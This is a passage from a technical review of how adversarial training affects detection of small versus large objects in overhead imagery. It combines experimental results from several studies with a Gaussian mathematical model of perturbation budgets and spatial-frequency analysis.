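They tested this on segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel, here as roof or not roof. The training images came from the AIRS dataset of buildings. The attack changed each pixel by up to 2 in a single step, a quarter of the limit in the HRSC tests. The IoU scores below are for labelled areas rather than boxes.

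| Training | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | New area, clean | New area, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| Standard, with images from two more datasets | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues concluded that resistance to attack and resistance to a change of place are uncorrelated, though adversarial training did raise the score in the new area by four points. Ordinary images from other places raised it by 22, so adversarial training was a poor substitute for more data. It also lowered the score on clean images of the original area by two points. This small loss is weak evidence of what happens to cars at ε = 8, because the targets were buildings and the perturbations were small.

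Their second experiment comes closest to a size comparison on overhead images. They trained SSD detectors on three datasets with typical target sizes of 32×32, 48×48 and 64×64 pixels. To save computing time, they replaced adversarial training with adversarial regularisation, which penalises the network when its features respond sharply to small changes in the input. The results may not carry over to adversarial training.

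The scores are the geometric mean of precision and recall. A detection counts as correct when its centre lies within 1.5 m of the object's true centre, so a loosely fitting box does not lower the score.

| Backbone and training | 32×32, clean | 48×48, clean | 64×64, clean | 32×32, attacked | 48×48, attacked | 64×64, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, standard | 53 | 66 | 78 | 30 | 51 | 66 |
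| VGG, regularised | 53 | 65 | 80 | 36 | 57 | 74 |
| ResNet, standard | 39 | 60 | 80 | 22 | 24 | 50 |
| ResNet, regularised | 43 | 49 | 81 | 20 | 29 | 69 |

On clean images, the score for the smallest targets stayed level when the backbone was VGG and rose by four points when it was ResNet. The only large loss was 11 points on the 48-pixel targets with ResNet, which does not fit the researchers' statement that the defence had no effect on clean data. Losses do not appear to grow as targets shrink.

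Target size seems to matter more under attack. The standard VGG detector lost 43% of its score on the smallest targets, 23% on the middle ones and 15% on the largest. With ResNet, regularisation raised the score under attack by 19 points on the largest targets and lowered it by two on the smallest. However, the three sets of targets come from different datasets, so their scenes, sensors and labels differ as well as their sizes.

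A single-step attack also makes a detector look more robust than it is. In *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, Dai (2024) attacked a standard YOLOv4 detector on NWPU VHR-10, an overhead dataset with ten classes, using a budget of 6. The detector scored 89.5 AP on clean images. A one-step attack cut this to 68.0, and ten steps of PGD from the same earlier implementation cut it to 7.1. On DIOR, a YOLOv4 detector fell from 71.7 AP to 43.5 and 5.4 under the same two attacks. ONERA's detectors would probably have scored much lower under a multi-step attack, and the pattern across target sizes might have changed.

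### Vehicles against stadiums

When scores by object size are unavailable, one could compare classes instead. A car in a DIOR image may be a few dozen pixels long at most, while a stadium or an airport can fill much of the frame. If the relative loss on overhead images is largest for small objects, vehicles and ships should lose a larger share of their AP than stadiums and airports.

Dai's results for the undefended YOLOv4, which had no adversarial training, show that class is a very rough guide to size. The table gives AP for each class on NWPU VHR-10 under PGD and under a variant designed to also distort the shape of the predicted boxes.

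| Class | PGD | PGD with box distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball diamond | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| Aircraft | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Tennis court | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Athletics track | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Ship | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Harbour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Storage tank | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Vehicle | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Basketball court | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bridge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Object size does not fully explain which classes score lowest under ordinary PGD. Vehicles are near the bottom, but bridges and basketball courts score even lower, though both are far larger than a car. Tennis courts scored 9.2 AP, while basketball courts, which are similar in size and shape, scored close to zero.

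In the second column, distorting the boxes made the attack stronger for most classes, but the AP for vehicles rose from 0.3 to 8.8. Dai attributes the rise to cars often standing close together, so that a box pushed off one car can overlap the next and count as a correct detection. This is less likely for stadiums, which are rarely built side by side. Vehicle scores therefore depend partly on how tightly the vehicles are parked, not just on how well the detector recognises them.

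A comparison between classes before and after adversarial training would face further difficulties:

- **Class frequency.** Detectors may need more examples to learn a class robustly than to learn it on clean images, so rare classes could lose more whatever their size. In AI-TOD-v2 the vehicles outnumber the aircraft by several hundred to one. An abundance of examples could partly offset the disadvantage of being small.
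- **Context.** An airport's box contains runways, terminals and parked aircraft, any of which can help to identify it. A ship at sea has a plain background, while the same ship in port touches a quay and other ships.
- **Shape.** A storage tank has a simple round outline. A bridge crossing the image diagonally fills very little of its box, so most of what the detector must enclose is water or road.
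- **Starting accuracy.** Classes start from different AP, so absolute and relative loss can rank them differently, and scores from after the training alone reveal neither.

Objects within a class also vary greatly in size. *ColorFD* (2026), a study of attacks on overhead detectors, uses 407 aircraft from 100 DIOR images. They range from about 30×30 to 300×300 pixels, about a hundredfold difference in area.

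Comparing how well the smallest and largest aircraft are detected, before and after adversarial training, would hold the class constant and the shape roughly constant. Image resolution would still differ, since many of the small aircraft come from coarser images, but this would isolate the effect of size far better than comparing vehicles with stadiums.

### Images shrunk before detection

Researchers often shrink a dataset's images before passing them to a detector. The 2023 defence's settings were consistent with those of earlier SSD defences, including MTD, for which Zhang and Wang mostly used images of 300×300 pixels. If the overhead images were also shrunk to this size, as seems likely, their small objects became much smaller.

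Shrinking an 800×800 DIOR image to 300×300 reduces a vehicle's length from 30 pixels to about 11, and a 30×30 object's area from 900 pixels to about 127. UCAS-AOD images are roughly 1,280×659 pixels, so fitting them into the same square also distorts them. A 30×30 object would become about 7×14 pixels.

Shrinking the images can hide part of the drop in detection accuracy caused by adversarial training. If a standard detector already misses most vehicles in the shrunken images, the absolute drop will look small. Shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail before training, so the test cannot show whether adversarial training would have made the detector lose that detail at full resolution.

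Shrinking the images could also exaggerate the loss from adversarial training. A vehicle that a detector finds easily at 30 pixels may be near the limit of detection at 11, where a slightly less sensitive network misses it. Whether shrinking overstates or understates the loss probably depends on how close the standard detector already is to failing. A fair comparison needs at least a standard detector trained on images of the same reduced size. Repeating both kinds of training on 800×800 images would show how much of the loss depends on the shrinking.

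### Small objects without an attacker

Detectors with no adversarial training can also have very large accuracy gaps between object sizes. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on people and vehicles in military footage, filmed partly from drones and partly from the ground. They used 640×640-pixel inputs, COCO's size classes and its strict average over IoU thresholds.

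The best AP on small objects in aerial images was 8.1, compared with 58.9 on large ones. RT-DETR, one of the best detectors overall, scored 7.7 on small objects and 54.9 on large ones without further training, so its small-object score was 14% of its large-object score. For Faster R-CNN, the figure was still 37% after adversarial training on COCO. A low score on small objects in overhead images therefore does not show that adversarial training did damage unless there is an earlier score to compare it with.

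Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how a detector's accuracy on small objects compares with its accuracy on large ones. When Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned RT-DETR on VisDrone, its AP rose by 0.4 points on small objects and fell by 15.2 on large ones. YOLOv5 gained 1.7 points on small objects and lost 34.9 on large ones. Adversarial fine-tuning on drone images introduces both a new kind of image and the attack, so the standard detector used for comparison should have had the same fine-tuning on the same images without the attack.

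These results do not isolate the effect of object size either. All the aerial footage came from one site in France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the landscape and weather differed along with the viewpoint.

Training a detector on foggy images is a closer parallel to adversarial training, because engineers can then measure how much worse it performs on clear ones. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) did this with a YOLOv5 drone detector in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. Many of the targets are small, although the images were taken from the ground rather than from overhead. The researchers added ten levels of artificial fog and trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy ones.

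They counted drones under 50 pixels as small, those from 50 to 90 pixels as medium, and larger ones as large, measured in frames 1,920 pixels wide. The detector received 640×640 images, in which a 50-pixel drone is only about 17 pixels across. The table gives their AP, averaged over COCO's IoU thresholds, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training and test images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
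| Clear training, clear images | 52.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Clear training, lightest fog | 25.1 | 33.4 | 45.2 |
| Clear training, thickest fog | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Mixed training, clear images | 44.8 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Mixed training, thickest fog | 5.9 | 7.5 | 12.7 |

Levy Birkental and colleagues expected fog to harm detection of small drones most. Their results support this better than their conclusion suggests, although they consider the evidence on small drones inconclusive. In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its AP on small drones, 98% on medium ones and 97% or 98% on large ones, but it found so few drones of any size that these figures show little about the effect of size. In the lightest fog, it lost 52% on small drones, 36% on medium ones and 24% on large ones. The detector with mixed training also lost the largest share of its AP on small drones between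 clear images and the thickest fog.

The drop in AP on clear images after the mixed training is more relevant here. AP fell by 8.0 points for small drones, 3.7 for medium ones and 4.6 for large ones, or 15%, 7% and 8% of the starting AP. Small drones therefore had the largest loss by both measures, whereas on COCO small objects lost the largest share but the fewest points. The two measures can agree here because the detector started with similar AP at every size.

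Training on degraded images may therefore harm detection of small objects more than that of larger ones, even when the degradation isn't designed to fool the detector. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, however, fog lowers contrast across the scene and does not adapt to the network's weaknesses. The fog made detectors miss drones or lose confidence in them, but it hardly affected how well the remaining boxes fitted, with the average IoU staying near 0.75 at every fog level.

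A third detector, trained on overhead images with random noise limited to the same strength as the attack, would help to separate the two possibilities. If training with random noise reduced accuracy on small vehicles in clean images as much as adversarial training did, the cause would be training on altered pixels rather than the attack itself.

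## A mathematical model of the perturbation budget and object size

A mathematical model can vary object size alone, whereas in real overhead images, objects of different sizes nearly always differ in class, scene or sensor too. The model below treats an object as a set of noisy pixels and compares the best rule for recognising it on clean images with the best rule under attack. It measures error rate, not AP, and the numbers in its examples are invented, so it can show how object size might matter, but not how much it matters in a trained detector.

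### Two classes of noisy pixels

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed the model to work out how many training examples robust learning needs. A patch of n pixels belongs to one of two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and its pixel values are

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

Pixel i averages μ_i in one class and −μ_i in the other, and z is independent Gaussian noise, scaled to a standard deviation of σ. For detection, the label +1 can stand for a vehicle and −1 for bare road. Subtracting the midpoint of the two class averages from each pixel makes those averages differ only in sign, so a pixel that is on average 20 grey levels brighter on the vehicle than on the road has μ_i = 10. We call μ_i the pixel's contrast.

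A linear rule multiplies each pixel by a weight w_i, adds up the results and answers "vehicle" if the total is positive. For vehicles, the total averages w·μ, with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The rule's error rate is therefore

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The fraction inside the brackets is the margin, the number of standard deviations between the average vehicle and the point where the answer flips. Weights proportional to the contrasts give the largest margin, ‖μ‖₂/σ. If all pixels have equal contrast, the margin grows with the square root of their number, so an object with four times the pixels has twice the margin.

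### The best rule under attack

An attacker who knows the weights and may change each pixel by up to ε does the most damage to a vehicle by lowering every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The total falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the error rate becomes

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

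If all the contrasts are positive, the numerator is the sum of w_i(μ_i − ε). A pixel whose contrast is below ε can only reduce this sum, so its best weight is zero. The other weights should be proportional to the numbers they multiply, as before, but those numbers are now μ_i − ε:

$$w_i=\max(\mu_i-\epsilon,\,0)$$

The best robust linear rule thus subtracts the budget from every pixel's contrast and ignores pixels whose contrast is no larger than the budget. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves this whether or not the classes are equally frequent.

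When the classes are equally common, more complicated rules do no better than the linear one, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) show in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. The attacker can move the two class averages towards each other by ε at each pixel, stopping where they meet. This leaves two Gaussian classes with contrasts of max(μ_i − ε, 0), which no rule separates better than the linear one. The remaining margin corresponds to the "adversarial signal to noise ratio" in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020). This ratio governs how well any method can learn to classify from a given amount of data.

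The robust rule loses clean accuracy only if the contrasts are uneven. If every pixel has a contrast of 10 and the budget is 4, all the weights shrink from 10 to 6. Their proportions stay the same, so the rule gives the same answers as before, whatever the object's size. A real car has uneven contrasts. Its dark windscreen may stand out from the road while its grey roof barely does, and the robust rule then discards the evidence from the roof even when the image hasn't been attacked.

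### The same budget at two sizes

Suppose that a quarter of an object's pixels have μ = 10 and the rest have μ = 4, with σ = 40 and ε = 4. One object has 100 pixels, slightly more than a car covers at 0.3 m per pixel, and the other has 900.

For the small object, the squared contrasts add up to 25×100 + 75×16 = 3,700. The standard rule's margin is the square root of this sum divided by 40, or 60.8/40 = 1.52. The robust rule ignores the 75 weaker pixels, because the budget cancels their contrast completely, and gives the other 25 equal weight. Its margin is 10×5/40 = 1.25 on clean images and 6×5/40 = 0.75 under attack. The large object has nine times as many pixels of each kind, so all its margins are three times as large.

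| Rule and images | Error, 100 pixels | Error, 900 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, clean | 6.4% | 0.0003% |
| Robust rule, clean | 10.6% | 0.009% |
| Standard rule, attacked | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Robust rule, attacked | 22.7% | 1.2% |

On clean images, the robust rule reduces the margin by 18% for both object sizes. The large object's margin is still 3.75 standard deviations, so the rule makes only about one more mistake per 12,000 large objects. The small object's margin was only 1.52 standard deviations before the reduction, and many examples lie close to the decision threshold, so the rule makes about four more mistakes per hundred small objects. Under attack, the rule gains about as much accuracy on small objects as it loses on clean images of them. For large objects, it gains two percentage points under attack and loses almost nothing on clean images.

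Nearly all the extra mistakes under the robust rule involve small objects, even though the rule multiplies the large object's clean error by about 35 and the small object's by about 1.7. Someone who compared only these ratios would conclude that adversarial training harms large objects most.

Intermediate sizes help relate the model to the measurements on photographs. Guessing is right half the time, so the last column uses accuracy above chance, which is 1 minus twice the error rate.

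| Object size in pixels | Standard rule, clean error | Robust rule, clean error | Points of accuracy lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 32% | 35% | 3 | 17% |
| 5×5 | 22% | 27% | 4 | 15% |
| 10×10 | 6.4% | 10.6% | 4 | 10% |
| 20×20 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 1% |

The relative loss keeps rising as the object shrinks. The absolute loss peaks at just under five points for objects of about 50 pixels, then falls because the smallest objects have little accuracy to lose. This could be why small objects on COCO lost the largest share of their AP but the fewest points.

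But the model fits COCO's large objects badly. With these contrasts, an object of more than 9,000 pixels would lose almost nothing, yet Li and colleagues' detector lost 23% of its AP on large objects. Something other than a shortage of pixels, such as unusual poses or partly hidden objects, must limit how well a detector recognises them. At best, the model can explain why small objects lose a larger share of AP than large ones.

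The loss also grows unevenly with the budget. At ε = 2, the small object's clean error is 6.8%, barely above the standard rule's, because the robust rule still uses the weaker pixels. At ε = 4 it is 10.6%, and it stays there for any larger budget below 10 because the rule keeps using the same 25 pixels. The error under attack continues to rise, and at ε = 8 it reaches 40% for the small object and 23% for the large one. If real objects behave similarly, the loss at one budget is a poor predictor of the loss at another.

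### Limits per pixel, on the total, and on area

A per-pixel limit allows more total change on a larger object. The L2 norm, a common measure of total change, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 4 at every pixel has an L2 norm of 40 on the small object and 120 on the large one.

Limiting the L2 norm itself changes both the attack and the best defence. According to Dobriban and colleagues, the best rule then behaves as if every contrast had shrunk by the same factor, 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂, where ε is now the limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. The weights keep their proportions, so when the two classes are equally common, the standard rule is already the most robust and clean accuracy does not fall. Small objects are still far easier to attack, because the same ε removes a larger fraction of their signal.

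The table compares the best rule's error under four limits, using the same contrasts and noise as before. The patch rows assume that the patch covers the strongest pixels and that the detector recognises the patch and ignores the pixels it covers. A patch designed to mislead the detector would increase the error further.

| Attacker's limit | Error, 100 pixels | Error, 900 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Change of 4 at every pixel | 22.7% | 1.2% |
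| Total (L2) change of 40 | 30.1% | 0.02% |
| Patch over a quarter of the object | 19.3% | 0.5% |
| Patch of 10×10 pixels | 50% | 0.007% |

When a limit applies to the total change across the whole image, the attacker can also concentrate that change on a small object. On an 800×800 tile, a change of 4 grey levels at every pixel has an L2 norm of 3,200. The same norm would allow a change of 320 grey levels at each of 100 pixels, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 255, or 107 at each of 900 pixels. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) notes that whole-image limits can allow easily visible changes to a small car, and proposes a separate perturbation for each object. Training with a whole-image L2 limit could therefore include images in which the attack has erased small vehicles.

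Patch attacks limit the number of changed pixels but allow each to change by any amount. A simple weighted sum has no protection, since one extreme pixel can outweigh all the others. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) gives a rule that first removes pixels flagged as unreliable and then discards the most extreme remaining values. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) finds a sharp threshold at roughly √n changed pixels. The best rule can neutralise the attack completely below this threshold, but no rule beats guessing above it.

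This threshold holds only in the limit of very many pixels, and it requires the evidence in each pixel to weaken as their number grows. Taken literally, it would make a patch scaled to the object more dangerous for large objects. The threshold would be 10 pixels for a 100-pixel object and 30 for a 900-pixel one, so a patch covering 5% of the object would fall below the threshold on the small object, at 5 pixels, and exceed it on the large one, at 45. But if contrast stayed constant, the untouched 95% of a large vehicle would easily identify it.

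Researchers usually set the patch's size relative to the image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses a 32×32 patch on a 416×416 image, about 0.6% of the area, and reports that 44.5% of COCO's objects are smaller than that. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) uses a 1% patch, which is larger than 47.2% of COCO's objects, and notes that a patch can cover such objects completely, making defence impossible. On an 800×800 overhead tile, 1% is 80×80 pixels, the area of about 70 cars at 0.3 m per pixel. *Area is all you need* (2023) finds that total area explains a patch's effectiveness better than whether it was optimised for small sizes. A fair comparison between object sizes would therefore scale the patch to the object.

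### Attacks on the surroundings

Detectors also use evidence from outside the object, such as the road around a car. In the model, these surrounding pixels have weights too, and each one the rule uses gives the attacker another way to lower the total.

Suppose the detector also uses a border five pixels wide around the object, where every pixel has a contrast of 2. The border adds 300 pixels to the 10×10 object's 100, but only 700 to the 30×30 object's 900. For the small object, the border lowers the standard rule's clean error from 6.4% to 4.0%. But an attacker who changes only the border, again by 4 per pixel, raises the error to 18.6%, and one who changes both the border and the object raises it to 45.7%. Under attack, a detector that ignores the border has an error of 26.9%. For the large object, the error is 0.003% when the attacker changes only the border and 8.0% when the attacker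 changes both.

The border also increases the loss of clean accuracy caused by robustness. Its contrast is below the budget, so the robust rule gives it no weight. The small object's clean error therefore rises from 4.0% to 10.6%, whereas without the border it would rise from 6.4% to 10.6%. The robust rule would still give some weight to surroundings with a contrast above the budget.

Experiments with real detectors show effects in the same direction. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018), patches placed in the background disturbed small objects more than large ones. The suggested explanation is that a network's fixed-size filters take in relatively more background around a small object. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) made a YOLO detector stop detecting a chosen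 category by using patches that overlapped none of the objects of interest. Limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more robust to these patches.

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) reports that changes to the surroundings in overhead images have stronger effects when the changes are larger and closer to the target. The model accounts for the effect of area directly. Distance would matter if the detector gave more weight to pixels near the target, which seems likely.

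Context can also help expose an attack. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) detects attacks by looking for inconsistencies between regions of a scene, and generally works better when the scene contains more objects. A crowded car park might therefore provide useful evidence even though each car is tiny. But an attacker who knows about such checks can try to satisfy them, and *ADC* (2021) presents attacks designed to do so.

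### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In the example, uneven contrast forced a choice between clean and robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an extreme case. One strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time. Each of d weak features has a mean of η in the direction of the correct class, with noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy once η reaches 3/√d. But an attacker with a budget of 2η can shift each weak feature's mean from η to −η, so that together they point to the wrong class.

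Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error of δ then has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that relies only on the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack.

A larger vehicle with the same paint keeps its contrast at every pixel and has more pixels, so its total evidence increases. The theorem above does not show that such objects are more fragile, because in Tsipras and colleagues' setting each feature can weaken as the number of features grows. A classifier with more pixels can then succeed with weaker evidence from each, and weak evidence is easily overturned. Some experiments also link size to fragility, but they vary the size of the whole input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes that high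 input dimensionality is a fundamental factor in adversarial examples, but leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

Large objects could also be at a disadvantage when training data is limited. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning in the Gaussian model can require more examples than standard learning by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it triples between 100 and 900 pixels. Their calculation assumes that noise also increases with the number of pixels, so it doesn't transfer directly to the example above. Some of the additional examples can be unlabeled, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019).

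Unequal class frequencies also create a trade-off, even under an L2 limit. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which the rarer class makes up 20% of cases, ‖μ‖₂ and σ are both 1, and the total budget is 0.5. The best robust rule is then the same as the standard rule for twice the imbalance, measured as the logarithm of the odds. By their formula, it misses 65% of the rarer class on clean data, compared with 38% for the standard rule. The shift is greater when ‖μ‖₂ is small, as it is for small objects. Vehicles are rare among the patches that a detector examines, so a similar shift could make it miss more of them. Lower confidence for every vehicle would reduce a count made at a fixed threshold, but not necessarily AP, which depends on how the detections rank.

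Dobriban and colleagues place three classes in a line, with 30% of cases in the middle one, and show that a robust rule can do best by never choosing the middle class. The region assigned to that class must be at least 2ε wide to be useful under attack. If it would be narrower, the best rule assigns the space to the neighbouring classes. A detector might stop predicting vans for this reason, since they fall between cars and lorries.

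Other researchers dispute that the trade-off is inherent in real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that classes in benchmark datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributes the trade-off to current training methods. In the Gaussian example, the trade-off is negligible for the 900-pixel object, whose classes hardly overlap. It is much less certain that a 90-pixel car is equally distinct from a patch of road clutter, and results on curated benchmarks of clear photographs cannot settle the question.

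*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which moves a feature from η to −η, because the result is not a proper adversarial example under the 2018 paper's definition. The objection seems strongest for faint targets, because if the budget can cancel most of a car's contrast, a person might also be right to call the altered patch road.

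Newer theory shows that the damage is limited but does not disappear. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that the robust boundary between two classes stays close to the best clean one if the classifiers are flexible enough. The greatest distance between the two boundaries shrinks in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the clean boundary is. A small shift does little harm if few examples lie near the boundary, but in the Gaussian example many small objects do. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of transformer learning to separate Gaussian classes, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

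### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes independent noise, but neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to vary together, because shadows and patches of worn asphalt spread across many of them. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem allows for correlated noise. If each 2×2 block of pixels shares the same noise and contrast, 100 pixels provide only as much evidence as 25 independent ones. The small object's clean error is then 22% with the standard rule and 27% with the robust one, and the large object's is 1.1% and 3.0%. The robust rule now adds about two percentage points to the large object's error, compared with almost none under independent noise. Correlation makes every object behave like a smaller one, so pixel counts alone understate how much the robust rule increases error on large objects.

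The proof that a linear rule is best depends on Gaussian noise. Schmidt and colleagues also study pixels that can only be +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of scanned handwriting. A detector can restore each pixel by rounding it to the nearer value, which cancels every attack with a budget below 1. Robust learning then needs no more examples than standard learning, whereas a linear rule without rounding needs many more. Overhead images contain many shades of grey, so rounding every pixel to black or white would destroy much of the evidence. But a deep network may find another non-linear rule that does better than is possible in the Gaussian model.

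The rule above decides whether a single patch at a known position contains a vehicle, while a detector must search the whole image. An 800×800 tile contains 6,400 non-overlapping windows of 10×10 pixels. If the detector raises its threshold until it averages one false alarm per tile, it finds 29% of the small objects in the example with the standard rule and 13% with the robust rule. It still finds practically all the large ones with either rule. This is only a rough extension, because the theorems don't cover unknown positions and real detectors examine overlapping windows. It does suggest that the comparison with a known position understates the disadvantage of small objects.

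The example gave both objects the same mix of strong and weak pixels. In a real image, pixels on an object's outline often cover some of the background too, which lowers their contrast. Outline pixels make up 42% of a 15×6 car (38 of 90) but only 13% of a 30×30 object. A larger share of the small object's pixels would therefore fall below the budget, and the robust rule would reduce its already thin margin by a larger fraction.

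## What adversarially trained networks do to fine detail

In the linear model, the best robust rule ignores pixels whose contrast is below the perturbation budget. Much of the fine detail in a photograph is that faint, so adversarial training may teach a real network to ignore it too. The network could still use the overall shape of a large object, but a car of 15×6 pixels consists of little except fine detail. To test whether adversarially trained networks ignore faint detail, researchers have altered images in controlled ways and recorded which changes harm a network's performance. Nearly all of these tests used classifiers and photographs in which one object fills most of the frame.

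### Spatial frequency

Any greyscale image is a sum of striped patterns that differ in width, direction and strength. One light stripe and one dark stripe make a cycle, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the input size for many classifiers, each cycle of a 7-cycle pattern is 32 pixels long, and the finest possible pattern has 112 cycles of 2 pixels each. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies carry thin lines, sharp edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the low ones and leaves faint outlines on a flat background.

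The fewer pixels an object spans, the finer the detail needed to identify it. Suppose that telling a car from a shipping container takes five cycles along its length. On a car 200 pixels long, each cycle covers 40 pixels, a low frequency that mild blur barely affects. On a car 15 pixels long, each cycle covers 3 pixels, close to the 2-pixel limit, so the same evidence is now among the highest frequencies in the image.

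### What a 2-pixel blur would do

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation σ is 2 pixels, the blur keeps 92% of the strength of stripes with a 30-pixel cycle, 29% with an 8-pixel cycle and less than 1% with a 4-pixel cycle. The centre of a uniform square w pixels wide keeps this fraction of its contrast with the background:

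$$\left[\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{w}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]^2$$

The error function, erf, gives the share of the bell curve that lies within the square's width. It is squared because the blur acts both across and down the image.

| Uniform object | Peak contrast kept |
|---|---|
| 4×4 pixels | 47% |
| 6×6 pixels | 75% |
| Car, 15×6 pixels | 87% |
| 30×30 pixels | nearly 100% |

An isolated car therefore remains quite visible, but cars parked close together become harder to separate. If two such cars are side by side, 2 pixels (60 cm) apart, the gap between them is as dark as the road before the blur. Afterwards the gap has 62% of the cars' original contrast and the centres of the cars have 87%, so only about a quarter of the difference between car and gap remains. A detector might draw one 15×14-pixel box around both cars. This box would have an IoU of 0.43 with each car, so at a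 threshold of 0.5 the result would be one false alarm and two missed cars.

The blur is only an analogy. No known study has found that adversarial training is equivalent to a blur of 2 pixels, or of any fixed width. A blur also weakens fine detail whatever its contrast, while the linear rule discards only faint detail. The rule would keep the edges of a white car on dark asphalt, because a budget of 4 grey levels is too small to hide them.

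### Stripes, filters and smoother weights

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one striped pattern at a time to photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. The stripes were strong, typically about 32 grey levels, and equally strong at every frequency. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. The same was true of a network trained on images with random noise.

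They also tested these networks, and one whose input was low-pass filtered during both training and testing, on common kinds of image damage. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each kind of damage, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Test images | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
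| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

Blurring lowered the standard network's accuracy by 24 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 5, so the adversarially trained network apparently made little use of the detail that blurring removes. Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial training biases a network towards low frequencies. Fog, which mostly changes the low frequencies, harmed the adversarially trained network more than blurring did.

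Lost detail seems to explain only part of the drop in scores on clean images. The low-pass filter removes cycles shorter than about 5 pixels, but the network given filtered images lost only 4 points on clean images, compared with 9 for adversarial training. If the filter removes at least as much detail as adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, lost detail accounts for less than half of the 9-point drop on CIFAR-10. The network trained on random noise lost under 3 points. It is similar to the control missing from the experiments on overhead detectors, although the noise and the attack may not have been equally strong.

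*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares the first-layer filters of a standard and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. These filters are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. A smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, averages the pixels under it and responds weakly to fine detail. The adversarially trained network's filters looked smoother, but the comparison was by eye, and 3×3 filters are too small to show smoothness clearly.

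The same group then smoothed a standard network's filters by hand, adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under PGD with a budget of about 8 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. The adversarially trained network scored 70.7% and 40.3%. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did and achieved only about a fifth of the robust accuracy. Some of the clean loss must come from the later layers, which were not trained with the new filters. Even so, Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

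### Shape and texture

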